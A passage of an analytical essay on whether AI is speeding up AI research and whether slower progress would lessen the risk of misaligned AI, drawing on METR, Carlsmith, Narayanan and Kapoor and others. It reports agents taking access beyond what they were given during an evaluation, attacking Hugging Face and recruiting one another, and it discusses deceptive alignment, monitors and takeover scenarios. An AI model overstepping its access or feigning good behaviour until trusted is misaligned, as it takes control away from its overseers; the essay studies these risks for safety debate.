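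The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

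In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. AI would have this effect if it supplied 80 per cent of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers themselves would need a much larger boost than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

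1. AI ability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if algorithms used to supply 60 per cent of the growth, they must now supply 160 where they once supplied 60, which is 2.7 times as much. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
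3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings her estimate to roughly ten times, which she calls very uncertain.

A tenfold boost in her sense means that every researcher does ten days of work in one day. This is close to the result of informal polls in which Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji on the messaging service Slack, said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement carries limited weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for providing little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

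The amount of code that staff produce is firmer evidence, and it suggests a smaller minimum gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated in July that if each line of code was as useful as before, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, a standard formula gives an increase by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The condition about usefulness may not hold, because AI makes code easy to produce and some of it may not have been worth writing by hand.

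### The case for research compute

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80 per cent figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then come from the extra compute.

He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

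software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and labour includes work done by AI. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers. If research compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But an extra chip is now worth more, because there are more ideas to test. If the company can buy more chips at a constant cost, it is worth buying them until research compute has doubled too. That multiplies progress by a further 2^0.45, or 1.37, exactly doubling it overall.

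On this account, labour supplies 55 per cent of the joint gain and research compute 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the whole acceleration to AI, less than half. If METR's doubling is right, AI labour alone would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, well below the AI Futures Project's 1.7.

The weak point is the cost of chips, which are scarce. A company that moves them to research must take them from customers or from training its next model. If the cost of an extra unit of compute doubled whenever research compute doubled, the same formula implies that the company would add only about 28 per cent more research compute when labour doubled. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then return to about 62 per cent. Tadepalli also infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Measuring it would settle much of the dispute, but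 METR's published statement rules out only faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different quantity.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, METR could reasonably count the resulting speed-up as due to AI. But that speed-up also required more chips, which an explosion on fixed hardware would not have. A company that already uses half of its chips for research can double that amount once by moving the rest, and then has to wait for new ones. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result supports regulations that restrict compute for research.

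His argument also implies a smaller boost than Cotra infers. If research compute grows in proportion to labour, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes two to three times the labour, rather than four to nine times. These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

### Did compute for experiments hold progress back?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far against the bottleneck objection, but Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis. The forecast also covers a company that keeps getting more chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if its chip supply stopped growing.

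In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. He concludes that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but not a shortage that becomes serious later, which he always thought more plausible. A doubling caused by labour alone would be strong evidence against an elasticity of 0.5, which caps the speed-up at 2 in the earlier table, but almost no evidence against 0.83, which caps it at 32.

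Even this conclusion assumes that labour caused most of the doubling while compute grew at its usual rate. If Tadepalli is right that research compute also grew faster than usual, the doubling is weaker evidence that labour can replace chips, and the strong bottleneck view is more plausible than Davidson allows.

After the assessment, Davidson is much more inclined to think that AI will soon automate AI research, because it is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, and thinks it could still go either way. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated further, and that society is not ready for that pace.

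### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

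The company had been close to this point for months. Its public risk report in August stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

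Cotra concludes from the November assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but both conditions leave room for doubt. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. A faster baseline would give a smaller ratio. Tadepalli's argument bears on the second condition, because research compute is one of the "other inputs" that the policy is meant to exclude. However, "plausibly attributable" is an easy requirement to meet, and even a 44 per cent share might be enough.

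In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate of the present speed-up. It does show that Anthropic expected progress to reach the required pace, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about such statements.

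### Tests that are running out

All the figures so far come from tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. These tests are becoming less useful as AI improves, because estimating an AI's ability requires some tasks it can do and some it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability. Nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

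On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. In the rest of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. For the longest tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need, because timing people directly would mean paying experts for months of work on each task, perhaps several times over, and better models might make the results out of date before the experts had finished.

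The models did worst on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of AI research, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links both results to the difficulty of using reinforcement learning where success is vague or slow to appear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the poor results.

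This is a serious gap in the evidence for a runaway, because people would still have to choose which experiments and tests are worth running. But the gap may close quickly. METR tested public models, and Anthropic had stronger ones that outsiders could not try. The results also cover only one point in time, so they don't show how fast judgement is improving.

These measurements don't cover physical work. A rise in the AECI is no evidence that an AI could run a chemistry laboratory, repair a power station or manage people building a factory. The paperclip scenario eventually requires all of these, and AI could improve at them much more slowly than at coding without this affecting the index.

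### Is the whole industry speeding up?

Anthropic may not be typical, and METR has not published a comparable study of any other developer. In April, Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the field by fitting several curves to past results and testing how well each one predicted data it had not used. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures, and the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This new training method could speed up progress whether or not AI had begun to do the research. Epoch's result therefore supports the view that progress has sped up, but not the claim that AI is speeding up its own development.

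Revenue is a rough alternative to benchmarks, because customers pay for work that is useful to them, including work that no test covers. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies he counts grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has been growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this acceleration may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

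### Will the pace double again?

Cotra's most alarming claim is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project has also brought its forecasts forward. All its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish forecaster gave even odds of this happening before 2029.

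These forecasts were prompted by a surprise. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the AI Futures Project starts from the 1.7 figure, so Tadepalli's objection, if correct, would weaken its case considerably. Neither forecast is based on direct evidence of how strongly the next improvement will feed back into further progress.

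AI researchers disagree about this as well. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, which would make the pace of progress harder to measure from outside. The sample is small and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration METR measured,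 so the interviews are better evidence of where researchers disagree than of what they believe now.

A simple calculation shows how hard it will be to recognise a runaway in time. Anthropic now makes about two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in every calendar year. If that continues, the next 21 months will bring 3.5 years' worth. If the pace instead doubles after every two years' worth, the first two will take 12 months, the next two will take six, and the two after that will take three. That makes six years' worth in the same 21 months, with the pace about to reach 16 times the old one. The two cases are identical for the first 12 months. Real acceleration would be smoother, so signs of it might appear earlier, but METR's uncertainty range for the present pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and a difference within that range would be easy to miss.

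## If progress is slow, does the danger go away?

If the acceleration at Anthropic fades and shortages of chips, data and robots hold AI back for decades, dangerous AI would arrive later and people would have longer to prepare for it. But the AI wouldn't necessarily be any safer when it arrived. Breaking the danger into parts, as Joseph Carlsmith did in 2021, helps show what slower progress would change.

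### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the case for concern into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. The short labels in the table are Thorstad's, and the last column is a judgement about what a bottleneck would directly change.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Direct effect of a bottleneck |
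|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would bring it, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | Lowers it, because such AI arrives later |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and use this AI | 80% | Little |
| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | None |
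| Power-Seeking: some systems in use do seek power, causing perhaps $1 trillion of damage or more between them | 65% | None on the motive, though a weak AI may not act on it |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Lowers it |
| Catastrophe: this loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | None |

The six figures multiply to 5.1 per cent. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. The product would double if Alignment Difficulty rose only to 50 per cent, Power-Seeking to 75 and Disempowerment to 55. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how the parts of the argument fit together than for their total.

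If bottlenecks halved the chance that such AI is possible by 2070, the total would fall to 2.6 per cent. But if the AI arrived in 2085 instead, the risk would only be postponed beyond the forecast period. The other five figures multiply to about 8 per cent, which is the risk once such AI exists, whatever the date. Delay lowers that risk only if something else improves in the meantime. For example, if defenders used the time to halve the chance of a failure growing into full disempowerment, the risk would fall to 4 per cent.

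Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both appeal to instrumental convergence, which bottlenecks don't affect.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a sudden leap either. He put less weight than earlier writers on very rapid progress, recursive self-improvement or a single dominant actor. His Disempowerment premise is about the combined power-seeking of all the systems in use, so no one system has to get far ahead of the rest.

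### How much did the older arguments depend on a leap?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in an interview that the classic AI risk arguments often involve a massive jump in a single system's abilities, and he saw no clear reason to expect one (*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He described an alternative in which AI takes over more tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already do most of those things far better, and many other very capable systems would also exist.

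If progress is gradual, people would probably see minor versions of a safety problem before extreme ones, because fairly competent systems would go wrong in ways that did limited damage. People could also build institutions in advance. Garfinkel compares this to climate change, which governments have long foreseen but not dealt with adequately. They are still much better off than if the climate had changed suddenly and without warning.

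A takeover is also harder when other AI systems of similar ability are ready to expose the attempt. In the off-switch calculation, an AI with poor odds of success left the switch alone. But this deterrent depends on the other systems not joining in, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another.

Some of Garfinkel's doubts have nothing to do with speed. Engineers already train systems to recognise faces without being able to define a face, so he questions classic arguments that stress how hard it is to state human preferences precisely. He also distrusts predictions based on counting possible designs. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects manufacturers to build aeroplanes that way. This second argument is stronger because it is about the process that will produce the AI. The face example shows that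 a machine could learn what people want, but Bostrom had already granted that a superintelligence would know this and might not care.

Some of the most worried researchers still expect a jump in AI ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. One of its examples is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. Go is a favourable example for the institute because a program can master it through self-play, as with chess. But if the institute is right about AI in general, we could not use slow progress up to human level to predict the pace afterwards.

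### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case for expecting society to have time to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. It distinguishes four stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, their adoption by a person or firm, and their spread through society. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks come mainly from use, so a burst of progress in the laboratory would not by itself change the world quickly.

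They start with high-stakes decisions, where they collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex tool shows why organisations are cautious. The health software company Epic built a system to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect the illness before doctors do.

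Ordinary work changes slowly too. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

The 2024 figures are now old, and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue in 2026 is hard to reconcile with slow adoption, though a company can spend a lot on AI without letting it make important decisions. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, argue that competition is already pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. AI developers are a particularly important exception to slow adoption because they use their own agents to write code and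 run experiments, which is the use that matters most for self-improvement. They have no customers to persuade and few outside rules to satisfy.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That is a fair objection to the analogy with electricity, because people decided how to rearrange factories to use electricity, whereas an AI could make such decisions itself.

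Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the paperclip story by arguing that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical roles before anyone gave it power over important decisions. A system that took orders too literally would fail in those roles. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also expect agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations.

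*AI as Normal Technology* classifies catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting a risk in a separate category and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because astronomers responded to the uncertainty by studying the asteroid more closely.

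In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their case for safety rests mainly on control rather than slow adoption. Control means limiting what an AI can do, whether or not its goals are good. Monitors can watch its actions, automatic cut-outs can stop it, and access rules can restrict it to the files and tools it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject the one about control. They also doubt that self-improvement would produce a superintelligence, because an AI can't remove limits in the outside world by improving its own design.

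### What changed in the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face incident challenges the claim that systems must earn trust before they gain power. OpenAI had not put the agents in charge of anything. They took access for themselves during an evaluation, the stage when the developer is supposed to find out whether a system is safe.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They had already granted in May, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

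They still think events support their belief in continuity. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. In their view, known control methods would have prevented the attack, and better ones can keep pace with more capable agents if companies and governments invest enough.

The first part of this argument is persuasive, because a small failure did come before a large one, as Garfinkel expected. The second part depends on what companies do with the warning, and the same essay criticises OpenAI for neglecting protections that already existed. Warnings also don't always reach the public promptly. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May.

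People who take the danger seriously also see value in slow progress. Millar quotes a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to improve AI more slowly. He feared that AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He also thought that AI was already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage and only lacked the ability. On that view, a chip shortage would be welcome because it would give people more time.

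### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

Trials in minor roles work well against clumsy systems but much less well against a system that behaves until people trust it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Suppose developers build 100 systems. Ninety are reliable. Nine are clumsy, with a 1 per cent chance of visibly misbehaving on each minor task. The last is patient and would misbehave only after gaining real power. After a thousand minor tasks, a clumsy system has about a 1-in-23,000 chance of a clean record, so the trials almost certainly expose all nine. The patient system passes every time, so it goes from being 1 of 100 untested systems to 1 of 91 that people have reason to trust.

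Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its internal workings, and they can use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit. Defences such as secure power grids would also limit the damage if a deceptive system got through. These measures are sensible, and the reply to the paperclip story needs them as well as the trials in minor roles. Nobody knows how well they would work against a system much more capable than today's.

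The evidence about current models is better, and they seem poorly suited to a long deception. Agents have abandoned their assigned goals under pressure, and METR judged the agents used inside AI companies to be weak at stealth. Waiting would also make sense only for a model that expected to stay in use. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, and the replacement may have different goals, so a model that waited could lose its only chance to act. Slow progress would weaken this protection, because each model would stay in use for longer and people would have more time to become dependent on it.

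### Losing control gradually

Control could also pass to AI gradually, with no decisive moment. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to get what people can measure than what they want. Police, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell whether they have prevented any. If AI systems run more and more of society by such measures, they may get better at improving the numbers while people lose the ability to understand what has gone wrong or to change course.

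*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument without assuming that any AI tries to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can fill more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each decision to replace people may make sense for the organisation making it, and organisations that hold back may lose out to rivals. *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's ideas to AI, similarly treats loss of control as a process that unfolds over time and may reinforce itself.

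Cautious adoption might encourage this process. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how the taxi company Waymo spent more than a decade teaching its cars to drive before it opened its fully driverless service to the public. By June 2026 its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. Waymo followed the path Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it ended with people handing over the driving. Today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and Skorburg thinks this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now. Closing it will mostly mean rebuilding human work around AI, which worries him more than a rebellion does.

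The gradual scenarios don't require a paperclip maximiser. They are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than for misbehaviour by individual agents. They assume that people who notice a loss of influence can't reverse it, although governments have often tightened control of a technology after it spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. The two sides may disagree more about whether such jobs would carry real authority than about the speed of change.

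The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) makes an argument closer to the original story, but without the intelligence explosion. He argues that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that competition will lead somebody to build it, and that some of it will be misaligned. He concludes that the misaligned AI will try to disempower people, because doing so helps with many different goals. Dung calls this outcome near-term, but 2100 is much further away than the five years that most of the bottleneck argument covers. His last step is the weakest because, as Thorstad objects, an agent may find power useful without pursuing it at any cost.

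### What would change each side's mind?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made predictions that could count against their view. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes an exchange on this with Scott Alexander, one of the people behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Alexander saw no reason why evolution should have brought human forecasters close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training, not biology alone. A contest could settle the question if the organisers decided in advance which tools the human team could use. If the humans could consult the AI they were competing against,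 it would be very hard for the AI to win clearly.

They also suggest watching how quickly AI is adopted. It would count heavily against their view if hospitals, courts or banks began handing major decisions to new AI models within months of their release, or if an agent did serious harm and hid it for a long time. They wrote in 2025 that a laboratory breakthrough should not count heavily against it. They accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

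People who think slow progress doesn't remove the danger would need evidence about what AI systems try to do before changing their minds. Slower growth in chips or test scores should mainly change when they expect the danger to arrive. They would have much more reason to reconsider if each generation of models overstepped its instructions less often than the last, even with no sign that anyone was watching. They would also need to see inspection methods reliably find hidden goals that researchers had planted in models as a test. For the gradual scenarios, the relevant evidence would be institutions taking decisions back from AI after it had served people badly, despite the drawbacks of doing so.

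Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to move quickly from human level to superintelligence. In August 2025 they were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A few years of slow progress before human-level AI would therefore give them very little evidence about what happens after it. Several years in which AI matched people at most kinds of work without pulling far ahead of them would be strong evidence against their view.

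## Does attention to the scenario crowd out more useful work?

People who accept that slow progress doesn't remove the danger may still think the paperclip scenario gets too much attention. Some critics argue that talk of runaway AI distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Others suspect that AI companies encourage such talk because it benefits them. A third possible complaint, closest to the bottleneck argument, is that the scenario diverts effort from work on the chips, power, data and adoption that determine how fast AI advances.

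### Attention to present harms

The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema* that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funding has to follow priorities. They would rather spend these resources on present harms such as mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effect of AI on workers. They accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile, but object to making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a widely signed statement had urged that May.

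The warnings grew much louder in September 2026. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), traces this to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he fears they will be unable to discuss anything else, including jobs and schools (interview in Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

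Richards and colleagues are most persuasive where the two aims conflict. Rules against releasing AI models openly make sense if the fear is an AI that spreads beyond human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help large companies keep a monopoly. A law written for the remote danger could then make a present problem worse, even if there were enough attention for both.

They also claim that work on extinction takes attention away from known harms, but not the reverse. That doesn't follow from limited attention. If a regulator has one team of engineers, a month spent auditing facial recognition leaves less time to check how well a company contains its agents. Some work helps with both, such as defences against AI that manipulates people, but not everything on their list does.

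The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers a similar complaint from the journal *Nature*. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a threat to eight billion people deserves attention at far lower odds than that.

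Price's principle is a good reason not to dismiss the scenario, but it doesn't determine how to divide a budget. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, but the next million dollars should still go elsewhere if nobody knows how to use it to reduce that chance. Price recommends working on both kinds of risk together, since the same institutions will have to regulate both.

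### What alarming headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

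Headlines about existential risk from AI raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for multiple tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051 against 0.05), and the larger third experiment found no significant effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without a correction, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if none were true.

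This is good evidence that a few headlines don't stop people caring about bias or job losses. A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because funders have to divide limited money between projects even if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

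No replication seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest later work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. If extinction moves people so little, it is unlikely to be crowding out their other concerns. Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to win support for safety rules.

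### How experts and governments divide their attention

Experts' concerns are widely spread. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a study that asked them to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 per cent choosing them, followed by the centralisation of power with 24 per cent and disinformation with 22 per cent. Random choices would have given each area 12.5 per cent, so even the most popular concern was only about twice as common as chance. A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by University College London also suggests that existential risk is not their main worry, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

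None of this evidence covers money or laws, and good figures on how funders and legislatures divide their resources between present harms and loss of control are hard to find. A simple comparison of shares could also mislead. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 90 of them on present harms. If alarming news then doubles the total to 200 hours, with 140 on present harms, their share falls from 90 to 70 per cent even though they get 50 more hours. To show that the scenario crowds out other work, a critic would need evidence that the hours spent on present harms fell, or that they would have risen faster without the scenario.

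Some present concerns have gained ground despite years of talk about extinction. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. She finds it suspicious that the chief executives' warnings came just as this opposition was growing. But her examples also show that people can organise against present harms while the warnings continue.

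### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Lennard argues that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not the executives believe what they say. Ball similarly says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, which Price quotes, claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

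Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was the most prominent person in 2026 to accuse AI companies of ulterior motives. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called the warnings irresponsible and said the companies were really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". Huang has a financial interest too, since a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. He also rejected Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse, saying it was not grounded in science. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had already called such estimates a "wild guess". Huang's own estimate of a 0 per cent chance that the world ends in 2030 has no better scientific basis.

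The critics also disagree about how the warnings affect investment. *Nature* thought they encouraged it, while Huang complained in January that they were scaring investors away. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the earlier boom: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting rush then made people more worried. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, but it also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

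Companies may well benefit from some of the talk about runaway AI, but that isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. Bostrom published the paperclip story in 2003, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies' interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't share it, and those people would need more access to the companies.

### Would the bottlenecks get more attention otherwise?

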